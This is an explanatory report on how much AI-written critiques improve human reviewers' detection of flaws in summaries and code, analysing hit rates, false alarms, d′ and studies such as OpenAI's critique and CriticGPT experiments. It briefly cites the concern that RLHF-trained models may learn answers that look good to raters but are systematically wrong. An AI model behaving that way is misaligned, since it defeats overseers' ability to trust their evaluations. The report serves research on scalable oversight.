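# How Much AI Assistance Improves Human Error Detection

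## How a gain in error detection is measured

In AI-assisted error detection, a person reviews a piece of work while an AI system points out possible flaws in it. The work may be a summary, a computer program, a factual claim or a record of what an AI agent did, and in many experiments a language model produced it. Studies call the person a labeler, rater, contractor or judge, all of which this report calls a "reviewer". The AI's help is often a critique, a written comment that points out a specific flaw. An experiment has to measure how many more flaws reviewers find with this help, how many unfounded complaints they add, and whether they do better than the AI alone.

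### Why people check AI output, and why they miss flaws

Much of the checking happens during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the highly rated ones. If raters miss a flaw in an answer, the model gets the same reward as it would for a good one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warned that a model trained this way might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically wrong. People also check outputs when they test finished models and monitor models in use. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, argue that checking gets harder with each generation of models, because the outputs grow longer and more complex while the reviewer's time and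 attention stay the same.

Experienced reviewers still miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent around fifty minutes reviewing each example, but they overlooked many bugs that AI critics caught. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the difference to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance), and then to the difficulty of some of the bugs.

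*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adds automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to give contrary information too little attention. Confirmation bias is the wider tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing beliefs. A reviewer who thinks the AI knows more than they do is especially likely to defer to it when they shouldn't.

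The argument for AI assistance is that confirming a bug is easier than finding it. A reviewer who would never have noticed an error in a long program can often verify it once a comment points to the line. But a comment can also flag a correct line, and the reviewer may believe there is an error there.

### What an experiment compares

The full design has three conditions: unassisted reviewers, assisted reviewers, and the AI alone. Experimenters must keep everything else equal. Saunders and colleagues assigned a different reviewer to each condition for every question, none of whom had seen the text before. In one of their studies, Recchia and colleagues instead asked the same people for their probabilities before and after a conversation with the model. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a fresh unassisted group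 alongside their assisted one. Raters get better with practice, so if the researchers had used an old baseline, they would have attributed some of that improvement to the AI.

The measured gain also depends on whether the human verdict comes from one person or several. In the first wave of the Google DeepMind study, individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, while the majority vote of several raters was correct on 80.6% of the same sentences. (The AI's verdict was also a majority vote, taken over as many as 50 samples.) A comparison between one assisted reviewer and an unassisted panel would therefore include a gap of several percentage points unrelated to assistance.

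### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

The hit rate $H$ is the share of real flaws, or of flawed items, that the reviewer catches. A false alarm is a complaint about something that is not a flaw, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound items that draw one. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. If a share $p$ of the items is flawed, then

$$\text{accuracy} = pH + (1-p)(1-F).$$

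Take an invented example. A reviewer judges 100 answers, of which 40 are flawed and 60 are sound.

| Invented example | Unassisted | Assisted | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers caught (of 40) | 16 | 26 | 30 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged (of 60) | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| Sensitivity index d′ | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.52 |

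Assistance raises the hit rate by 25 percentage points, which is the absolute gain. The relative gain is 62.5%, because hits rise from 16 to 26. The same result can also be reported as a 42% fall in misses, from 24 to 14. All three figures are correct, so readers need to know which measure a headline figure uses to interpret it.

Accuracy rises by only 4 points, because the ten extra hits add 10 points and the six extra false alarms subtract 6. In general the change in accuracy is $p\,\Delta H - (1-p)\,\Delta F$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are flawed and $\Delta H$ and $\Delta F$ are the changes in the hit and false-alarm rates. The result therefore depends on how common flaws are. If the reviewer keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates but only 10 of the 100 answers are flawed, assistance lowers accuracy from 85% to 78.5%. Assistance raises accuracy only when more than about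 29% of answers are flawed. An experiment in which half the items are flawed can thus show a gain in accuracy that would become a loss in ordinary work, where flaws may be rare. Accuracy also gives a missed flaw and a false alarm the same weight, which few people who review medical advice or security code would accept.

Sample size is another reason to look at more than one number. If the two groups in the example were separate samples, the 25-point gain in hits would probably be too large to attribute to chance, while the 4-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

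In some studies, experimenters cannot compute $F$ because reviewers write free comments on a program, and there is no fixed list of sound items that a reviewer could wrongly flag. They instead report the share of complaints that are invalid, or how often a review contains a "hallucinated bug", the usual name for a false alarm in work on AI critics. In the invented example, the number of false alarms doubles with assistance, but the share of complaints that are invalid rises only from 27% to 32%.

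*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit" for accepting correct AI advice and "false alarm" for accepting incorrect advice, and counts both only where the person first disagreed with the AI. Its hit and false-alarm rates describe trust in the AI, unlike the detection rates above.

### Better detection or more complaining?

A reviewer who starts to complain about everything will catch every flaw. To separate better judgement from a greater readiness to complain, psychologists use the sensitivity index d′ ("dee-prime"):

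$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of the curve lies. For the unassisted reviewer, the quantile of 40% is −0.25 and that of 10% is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.03. This measure is based on a model in which the reviewer feels some suspicion about every answer, feels more on average about flawed answers, and complains whenever suspicion passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed answers and that for sound ones, in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′, and pure guessing gives a d′ of zero.

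The assisted reviewer scores 1.23 and the AI alone 1.52, so assistance did improve detection in the example, though by less than the hit rates suggest. The formula also allows a rough breakdown of the gain in hit rate. If the unassisted reviewer had simply flagged errors more readily, until the false-alarm rate reached 20%, the hit rate would have risen to about 57%. On this model, about 17 of the 25 percentage points come from a lower threshold and only 8 from better discrimination.

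The index assumes bell curves of equal width, and it becomes infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. A common fix for the infinite values is to add 0.5 to the count of events and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. With the correction, a reviewer who flags none of 60 sound answers gets a false-alarm rate of 0.5/61, or 0.8%.

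### Augmentation and complementarity

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards of success. Augmentation means the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, which most later work calls complementarity, means the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation can be enough where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Otherwise, they point out, people who praise human-AI teams usually mean synergy, since an organisation could simply use whichever performs better alone.

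Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, put the stricter standard as an inequality. With $L$ for the average loss, for example the error rate, complementarity requires

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}},\, L_{\text{AI}}).$$

The hypothetical reviewer makes 30 errors unassisted and 26 assisted, while the AI alone makes 22. This is augmentation, because the reviewer improves with assistance, but not complementarity, because the AI does better alone. An experiment that didn't test the AI alone would show only the improvement, and most experiments don't test it. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and only 171 of those effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. When researchers do include this measurement, they often find that the team performs worse than the better of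 the human and the AI alone.

The potential for complementarity depends on whether the human and the AI make different mistakes. In an example from Hemmer and colleagues, the AI gets 13 of 25 decisions wrong, the human gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. A team that always picked the right partner would make only those 5 errors. To make fewer, the two would have to work out together an answer that neither had alone. If the actual team makes 9 errors, that is 4 fewer than the AI alone, or 31% of the possible reduction of 13.

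One more measurement shows whether reviewers keep the independent judgement on which all this depends. Shi and colleagues compute the reviewers' accuracy separately for items where the AI is wrong and items where it is right:

$$q_0 = \Pr(\text{human right} \mid \text{AI wrong}), \qquad q_1 = \Pr(\text{human right} \mid \text{AI right}).$$

Suppose that in the invented example, the unassisted reviewer is right on 12 of the 22 answers that the AI misjudges, and the assisted reviewer on 6. On the other 78, the unassisted reviewer is right on 58 and the assisted reviewer on 68. The totals are still 70 and 74, but $q_0$ has fallen from 55% to 27%. This is over-reliance, which means that the reviewer accepts the AI's wrong verdict where they would have done better without it. The loss also matters for hybridization, which uses the AI's verdict on some items and a person's on the others, usually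 according to the AI's confidence. A perfect selection between the AI's verdicts and the unassisted reviewer's would be right on 90 answers. With the assisted reviewer, the maximum is 84, because this reviewer shares more of the AI's mistakes despite being more accurate overall.

### Planted and natural flaws

Computing a hit rate requires knowing where the errors are. Researchers can plant errors in the work or use natural ones, which the work's author, human or model, made without being asked to. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses planted errors because natural ones are hard to control when the same reasoning appears in several formats. Each of its 42 faulty traces contains exactly one intended error, verified by hand.

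Planted flaws can be too easy to detect. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve AI models review hardware designs that contained either a real bug that a language model had written or a planted one. On identical designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, while rejecting the correct version about equally often (22% and 21%). This may be because a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, for example by flipping a comparison, while a model's own bug is part of code generated to look right.

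The gap is much wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tests an automatic score used to decide whether to withhold an answer drawn from a database. Fixed rules withheld every planted error of the kinds they covered, and checks by an AI judge withheld 70–90% of theirs. The score withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. Even the high figures overstate how well the score detects errors, because it also withheld a third or more of the correct answers that the experimenters had left unchanged.

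These two studies tested automatic reviewers, and human reviewers may respond differently. However, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) gave 917 students AI-written code with natural and injected bugs, and the injected bugs were also typically small, local changes.

Experimenters can also plant errors that are harder to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each one as if they had caught it in code review, and check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The resulting bugs were more severe than the natural ones in the study and harder for people to catch. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, filters out the easy ones. In its extension beyond machine learning, the filter kept 604 of 741 errors in one batch and 299 of 1,726 in another. The difficulty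 of planted flaws is therefore largely the experimenter's choice, and an assistance effect measured at one level of difficulty may not hold at another.

Natural flaws avoid the artificiality of planted ones, but they introduce a selection bias. The natural bugs in the study by McAleese and colleagues came from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear issue, so a person had already found every one of them. Such a set leaves out the flaws that people never notice, where assistance would matter most. Planted flaws introduce a subtler bias in favour of the AI. The critic in that study had been trained mostly on planted bugs, so a test on planted bugs resembled its training more closely than a test on natural ones did.

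### Who decides what counts as a flaw

If experts miss flaws too, their judgment is an unreliable standard for an AI that might see more than they do. Saunders and colleagues faced a simple version of this problem. Reviewers who saw many critiques wrote more of their own, but the researchers could not tell from the count alone whether the reviewers had found real flaws or accepted bad suggestions. They therefore had people write deliberately misleading summaries and declare the flaw they had in mind. These writers later checked whether other reviewers had found the declared flaw, and judged whether each further critique was valid. The declared flaw is about as certain as ground truth gets, but the validity of the other critiques still depends on one person's opinion of their own text.

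Scoring is simple when questions have a correct answer key. Shi and colleagues admitted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and came from experts or curated keys. That is a sensible threshold, but the remaining label errors can still distort the measured gain. If one label in ten is wrong in a two-way judgement, a perfect reviewer scores 90%, and a true gain of 4 points appears as 3.2, provided that the errors in the key are unrelated to the reviewer's. But they may well be related. If the people who wrote the key missed the same flaws that ordinary reviewers miss, the scoring counts a real flaw found by an AI as a false alarm.

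In the Google DeepMind study, three raters trained in fact-checking judged each of the 1,918 sentences, and the majority verdict became the official label. This reduces the effect of one rater's carelessness, but it does little about a blind spot that all three share. Automatic tests also have blind spots. *RTLReviewBench* used simulations to decide which hardware designs were faulty. Before an audit of those simulations, most models appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source, but much of this apparent weakness came from faults in the scoring.

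### Three views of the evidence

Saunders et al. and McAleese et al., all then at OpenAI, argue that critiques reveal flaws people would otherwise miss. In the Saunders study, reviewers found the declared flaw in misleading summaries 45% of the time with model-written critiques and 27% of the time without them. In the McAleese study, contractors who used the critic model CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive code reviews than contractors who worked alone.

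Recchia and colleagues suspect that assisted people mainly inherit the model's accuracy, by answering when they know the answer and deferring to the model when they don't. A method of assistance should therefore be judged by whether it beats just deferring to the model. The simple methods that the researchers tested brought no overall advantage.

Jain and colleagues, and later Shi and colleagues, argue that the gain depends on what reviewers are shown and which cases they judge. Seeing an AI's evidence may help reviewers in cases where its verdict would mislead them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports the claim that the cases matter. It found that one form of assistance improved accuracy when the AI was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong.

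## The case for model critiques: flaws found in summaries

The view that critiques reveal flaws people would otherwise miss comes from an experiment OpenAI published in June 2022, the first to measure the effect directly. Saunders and colleagues assumed that critiques are easier to judge than the work itself. If so, a developer could train a model to write critiques, with people checking them, and then use it to help people judge harder work. To test whether critiques help, the researchers chose topic-based summarization, in which a summary covers one aspect of a text, such as what happened to a missing character in a story.

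### How the experiment worked

The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles. The researchers picked long ones, very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, to see a larger effect. Each question had three answers. The team's best model wrote one, a contractor wrote one honestly, and the same contractor wrote a deliberately misleading one, aiming for a severe but hard-to-spot flaw. Six reviewers worked on each question, so that every answer had one reviewer with help and one without.

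Reviewers had to write as many different critiques as they could think of. They had no time limit, and OpenAI asked them to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. It also told them to read only as much of the text as they needed. They graded each critique from minor to critical and rated the whole answer from 1 to 7.

Assisted reviewers also saw up to eight model-written critiques, with duplicates removed. The critiques appeared in order of helpfulness score, the model's own estimate of the chance that a person would find the critique valid and useful. Reviewers could copy a critique into their review with one click and edit it there, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The model had to produce critiques even when an answer was perfect, so reviewers also had to reject bad ones.

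In one published sample, a misleading summary credited Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs with preventing offences by judges, although nothing in the article gave the ministry any power over judges. The unassisted reviewer complained only about missing duties, while the assisted reviewer adopted a critique that named the error. In another sample, the summary listed some duties of the Isle of Man Treasury but left out that there were almost 50 in all. Neither reviewer noticed the omission. The assisted reviewer instead adopted a critique about the customs division that scored 0.04 out of 1 for helpfulness.

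Some of the planted flaws were obvious. Two of the ten misleading answers in the published samples consisted only of the words "No answer", and reviewers caught both without help.

### Planted flaws, and how firm the gain is

The misleading summaries gave the cleanest result, because the people who wrote them had stated the flaw in advance. The table gives the published figures and adds the size of each difference in standard errors and the number of invalid critiques.

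| Misleading summaries | Unassisted | Assisted | Difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 | +18 points | 2.5 |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 | +0.34 | 3.0 |
| Valid and novel critiques per answer | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.8 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% | −2 points | – |
| Invalid critiques per answer | 0.23 | 0.39 | +0.16 | – |

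The ± figures are one standard error, not the 95% margin that many readers will expect, which would be about twice as wide. If the two groups are independent, the standard error of the 18-point difference is

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval for the difference is about 4 to 32 points. If assistance had no effect, a difference this large would turn up in about one in a hundred experiments. Both groups judged the same answers, so a paired analysis might narrow the interval somewhat. But the standard errors suggest there were only 80 to 100 misleading answers, so the result depends on the assisted group catching perhaps 14 to 18 more of them. Assistance very probably helped, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

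The study's best-known figure, "50% more", has been used for more than one result. Saunders and colleagues use it for the planted flaws, where it understates the measured gain, since going from 27% to 45% is a relative increase of 67%. (The interval around that ratio runs from roughly 9% to 150%, which is too wide to distinguish 50% from 67%.) OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), uses it for flaws that reviewers found in model-written summaries. Nobody had identified the flaws in those summaries beforehand, so that figure counts reviewers' complaints.

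Assisted reviewers also missed 55% of the planted flaws, despite having unlimited time and instructions to be thorough.

### The false complaints that came with it

Assistance barely changed the share of critiques that the summary writers judged valid. But reviewers wrote more critiques with assistance, so the number of invalid ones also rose. Dividing the number of valid critiques by the valid share gives a total of 0.85 critiques per answer without assistance and 1.35 with it. Invalid critiques therefore rose from 0.23 to 0.39 per answer, or about 70%. Assistance added roughly one invalid critique for every two valid ones.

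That may be worthwhile if missing a flaw is worse than making an unnecessary check. However, the figures come only from misleading summaries, all of which had a flaw by design. The study has no false-alarm rate for sound answers, where a critic that must always find something would presumably do the most harm.

The researchers also report that assisted reviewers found more valid and novel critiques, presumably meaning real flaws that the author had not declared. The difference is less than one standard error, so it could easily be zero.

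### Model-written summaries and lower ratings

Reviewers wrote more critiques of all three kinds of answer when they had model critiques to help them. For the model's own summaries, the share that received at least one critique rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. The flaws in these summaries occurred naturally, and flaws of this kind matter most in training. The lower ratings show that the critiques changed reviewers' overall opinion of the summaries.

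When people change their opinion of a piece of work after reading a critique, the new opinion isn't necessarily more accurate. They may mark the work down simply because they have read a list of faults. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), a study of dialogue, people rated a chatbot's reply, then saw the issues GPT-4 had detected in it and could revise their rating. Their ratings moved towards the model's, though some people's moved much more than others'. The same movement would appear whether GPT-4 was right or wrong.

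Real flaws could be small. One honest human summary in the OpenAI samples placed two co-workers at a "court" when the story was set at a golf course. The unassisted reviewer gave the summary 7 out of 7 with no complaints, while the assisted reviewer adopted a critique about the golf course and gave it 5. The critique was correct, but whether the error deserves a two-point deduction is a matter of taste.

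Assisted reviewers also did less of the searching themselves. They used about as many model critiques as unassisted reviewers wrote in total. Their own total was about 1.5 times as high, so they must have written only about half as many critiques from scratch as unassisted reviewers did. Many of the model critiques they used probably pointed to flaws they would have found anyway. This doesn't undermine the count of planted flaws found, but it does mean that the model's suggestions partly replaced the reviewers' work as well as adding to it.

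### More critiques shown, more critiques found

Earlier in the project, the team had varied the number of critiques on display:

| Critiques shown | Critiques found per answer | Minutes per answer | Minutes per critique found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 8.5 |
| Four | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 4.8 |

The first four critiques added 0.32 to the number found and the next four added 0.25, so there was little sign of diminishing returns. Reviewers took about the same time in all three conditions. Four critiques may have made them slightly faster, but the difference is about one standard error. In the main experiment, assistance also had no appreciable effect on time once the researchers adjusted for the extra critiques, each of which was associated with about one more minute.

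A dose-response curve like this is good evidence that the critiques caused the increase, but weaker evidence that the additional flaws were real. A reviewer who accepted a fixed share of the critiques shown, regardless of their validity, would produce almost the same curve. Saunders and colleagues give no validity figures for this trial.

They also tried adding quotations from the text to support each critique. This saved reviewers a little under a minute but did not change the number of critiques they found. Automatically highlighting the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

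### What kind of flaws, and compared with what

Most of the additional critiques were minor, and most were about coverage, meaning the summary had left something out. Critiques of inaccuracies and of major or critical flaws also increased, but by less. Saunders and colleagues admit that some of the critiques were nit-picking.

Reviewers were told to read only as much as necessary, and they couldn't notice that a summary omitted something from a page they hadn't read. The model had the whole text as input, so some of the gain may have come from making up for skipped reading. Reviewers who had read everything would have been a tougher comparison. But people who rate thousands of answers for a living probably do skim, so the comparison may be fairly realistic, though it measures something narrower than the limits of human attention.

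OpenAI also trained the critic to imitate critiques from the same pool of contractors it was assisting, using more than 15,000 critiques for this task. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make their reviewers more careful, and they consider it unlikely that a model trained this way would produce a critique that none of the contractors could have written. Reviewers rated the model's critiques as helpful substantially less often than human ones.

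One result in the paper doesn't support the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than answers. Reviewers agreed about 75% of the time when they compared critiques, no more often than when they compared answers. This doesn't refute the assumption, because the result measures agreement about which critique is more helpful, not accuracy about whether a critique is true.

OpenAI concedes that people understand these summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. That leaves less room for critiques to help, so the gain could be larger on harder work. It could also be smaller, because a reviewer who cannot follow the work may not be able to check the critique.

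### The comparison task that OpenAI abandoned

Before settling on critique-writing, the researchers tried a task closer to how raters usually work in RLHF, choosing the better of two answers. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as correct and tested whether one person with critiques would match it more often. The improvement was statistically significant with human-written critiques, but small and not significant with model-written ones. The researchers saw reviewers get faster, but measuring any effect took so much labeling that they dropped the design.

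The researchers then switched to critique-writing, partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure there. This is a sensible way to start a research programme, but it means the famous result comes from the more favourable of two designs. The model's critiques had no clear effect on verdicts, which are what RLHF requires.

The standard in the comparison task was arguably unfair to assisted reviewers, since acting on a flaw that all five unassisted people had missed would count as a mistake. However, reviewers given human-written critiques were judged by the same standard and still did clearly better. The model's critiques more likely failed to produce a clear gain because they were not good enough, although the result is too noisy to rule out a modest benefit.

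### The model's own verdict

The main experiment did not test the AI alone, but another test in the same paper comes close to that comparison. The model could also score how likely an answer was to contain a flaw, without identifying the flaw. The researchers used two methods to pick the better answer from pairs of model answers to the same question. One method used the model's score, and the other had a person judge whether a critique of each answer was valid and how severe the problem was. The researchers then used human ratings to compare the answers each method picked.

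Choosing summaries by the model's score worked better than choosing them by people's judgments of its critiques. The choices improved when people judged eight critiques per summary instead of one, but they still seemed to fall short of those made by score. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the model may have knowledge about flaws that it does not put into its critiques, and they found no sign that this gap shrinks in larger models. A less interesting explanation they offer is that the score may reflect an author's writing style and which authors tend to make mistakes.

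The people in this test judged the critiques rather than the answers, so the test isn't a full comparison of assisted reviewers with the AI. The results also varied by task. Selecting by critique did better than selecting by score on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, but in those tasks an automatic check with access to the correct answers replaced the human judge, which gave the critiques an advantage.

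### An old model, and the nearest later tests

OpenAI trained the critic, an unnamed GPT-3-style model, only by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The model predates ChatGPT and is more than four years old, so its results are weak evidence of how good a current critic would be.

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability and found that the better ones wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. Reviewers found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' answers, compared with under 15% for the worst. But the researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

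OpenAI released the data from the assistance experiment, including the critiques shown and used, the ratings and the declared flaws. There seems to be no published reanalysis or exact replication. The researchers had warned that the setup would be difficult to repeat because it needed large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training. Others have used the training data for different purposes. *RL4F* (2023), for example, used the human-written critiques to train a model to give feedback.

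The closest thing to a replication with planted flaws is *GenAudit* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which tested a fact-checking tool. Participants looked for errors that the researchers had added to summaries of news articles. The tool marked suspect words, proposed corrections and highlighted the relevant evidence in the article. Each participant had it for half of the summaries. They found 62.2% of the erroneous words without the tool and 79.4% with it. The 17-point gain is close to OpenAI's 18, although the studies count different things and the tool offered more than critiques. In a separate evaluation on summaries by eight models, about 95% of the words the tool marked were real errors, but it found only about 40% of the erroneous words. The tool may have helped partly because it rarely raised false alarms, which makes it easy for reviewers to trust.

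The closest test on natural flaws is less encouraging. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 96 short-story summaries written by GPT and Claude models. Three annotators checked them sentence by sentence and found errors in 35. Of these, 21 counted as hard because one annotator had missed the error. Three new workers then judged the summaries after reading several possible inconsistencies suggested by GPT-4, and flagged 16 of the 21 hard cases. Three of the study's authors, working without suggestions, flagged 11. Each group flagged 13 of the 14 easy cases.

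The support for model critiques looks weaker once false alarms are counted. Subbiah and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of sound summaries that a group correctly passes. It was 61.9% for the assisted workers and 68.7% for the authors. These figures imply that the assisted workers flagged 36 of the 61 summaries that the original annotators had passed (a false-alarm rate of 59%), while the authors flagged 19 (31%). The sensitivity index d′ was therefore about 0.7 for the assisted workers and 1.0 for the authors. The assisted workers flagged more summaries than the authors but were, by this measure, no better at telling good ones from bad.

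This calculation is probably too harsh on them. Subbiah and colleagues checked the disagreements by hand and found that each method had caught genuine errors the others missed, so some of those 36 flags were correct. The groups also differed in more than the assistance they received, and no unassisted workers did the same task. But some of the flags were false alarms. For one story, GPT-4 suggested three inconsistencies, all wrong, and one persuaded the workers to reject the summary.

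The summaries had also become harder to check. Seven of the nine faulty summaries by GPT-4 were hard cases, compared with one of the five by ChatGPT. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a better critic may not bring a bigger gain, because the flaws that remain in better summaries are harder for the critic to find and for the reviewer to confirm.

In all of these studies, it is hard to establish which criticisms are correct. To provide a firmer standard, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with specific errors marked by experts. By then, McAleese and colleagues had run a similar experiment on computer code, using larger models and reinforcement learning. They describe the summary study as their closest predecessor.

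## The case for model critiques: bugs found in code

Two years after the summary experiment, OpenAI tried the same idea on code with a much stronger critic. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on Python code that ChatGPT had written. They compared its reviews with reviews by contractors who worked alone and by contractors who started from its comments. They chose code partly because it is easier to establish that a bug is real and important than to establish the same about a complaint about ordinary prose.

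One published sample shows the kind of critique the contractors worked with. ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir_old", would also pass, which is a security hole. It also warned about opening the file in read-only mode and printing error messages, but exaggerated how serious these problems were.

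### Where the bugs came from

The researchers tested reviewers on two sets of faulty code. For the first set, contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers. In the paper's example, a contractor changed a function that returned a list of *n* separate empty lists so that it repeated a single empty list *n* times. The output looks the same, but adding an item to one list now adds it to all of them.

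OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the rule that an AI critic had to miss each bug at least once, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the research team and the critics to find. The procedure favoured bugs that ChatGPT or an early version of CriticGPT sometimes missed, which made the test harder for the AI, but the bugs also resembled CriticGPT's training data, which made it easier. It is unclear which effect was larger.

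The second set contained the natural bugs that earlier raters had already caught, so every answer in both sets had a known bug. Like the summary study, this one left out correct work, so its main results don't measure how often assisted reviewers would find fault with correct code. The false alarms it reports are invented problems in reviews of code that also had a real bug.

### How the critic was built, and why length matters

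Contractors rated several critiques of each answer, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their ratings. It then trained CriticGPT to write critiques to which the reward model gave high scores. When CriticGPT reviews code, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each of them. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false alarms. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique.

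McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that a critique was more likely to catch a bug when it made more claims. They do not know how many claims per critique would produce the best training data. People working alone made fewer comments than the models, so part of the models' higher hit rate may come from making more comments.

### People and models working separately

The contractors came from the same pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them.

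Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than these contractors did. The paper plots the catch rates without printing their values, but it reports that raters preferred model critiques of this code to human ones more than 80% of the time. ChatGPT had only a written prompt, so much of the models' advantage must have come from their general ability and not from CriticGPT's special training.

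McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' low score mainly to short reviews. The short reviews may reflect effort or habit more than ability, and the contractors might have caught more if OpenAI had pressed them to list every possible problem, as it did in the summary study. McAleese and colleagues think it is surely possible to find people who would outperform these models, but their result is about the people who were actually rating ChatGPT's code.

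The code study also complicates a finding from the summary study, where the model's score for an answer was a better guide than people's judgments of its critiques. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to tell whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so a critique can contain information about a flaw that a model's verdict alone does not.

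### What assisted contractors added

Assisted contractors opened a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, edited them less often, and seldom added new ones.

Other contractors then rated the critiques, and nobody rated their own work. They saw four critiques of the same code side by side, with a description of the known bug, and did not know who or what had written them. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint), and whether it contained a made-up problem.

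Assisted contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than unassisted ones. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's reviews but more than unassisted contractors' reviews. The paper's charts give no exact values for these differences either.

The way contractors used the form probably explains this pattern. They added few comments, so their reviews could not be much more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They deleted some of its false alarms but kept others that they would never have raised themselves. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a made-up bug.

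OpenAI could also reduce false alarms without a person by lowering the bonus $\lambda$ so that CriticGPT makes fewer comments, but the model would then miss more real problems. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors assisted by CriticGPT achieved a better combination of comprehensiveness and false alarms than CriticGPT alone did at any setting they tried. The value of this improvement depends on how much harm false alarms do. A developer who cared only about missed bugs would gain little from adding the contractor.

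### What "60% of the time" means

OpenAI announced that people with help from CriticGPT outperform people without it 60% of the time. That figure is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted review, not a count of bugs found. A share of 50% would mean no preference.

The paper reports these preference rates for the natural bugs with 69% intervals, or about one standard error on each side. The table shows the intervals converted to the more usual 95%.

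| Reviews of code with natural bugs | Preference rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted contractor over unassisted contractor | 60.4% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT alone over unassisted contractor | 62.8% | 58–67% |
| CriticGPT alone over ChatGPT alone | 62.7% | 57–69% |

Raters' preference for assisted reviews over unassisted ones is too large to be due to chance. But CriticGPT's reviews alone did at least as well against those of unassisted contractors, so raters' overall preferences give no evidence that contractors' filtering improved the reviews. This is a little surprising, because raters had instructions to favour accurate critiques and penalise nitpicks.

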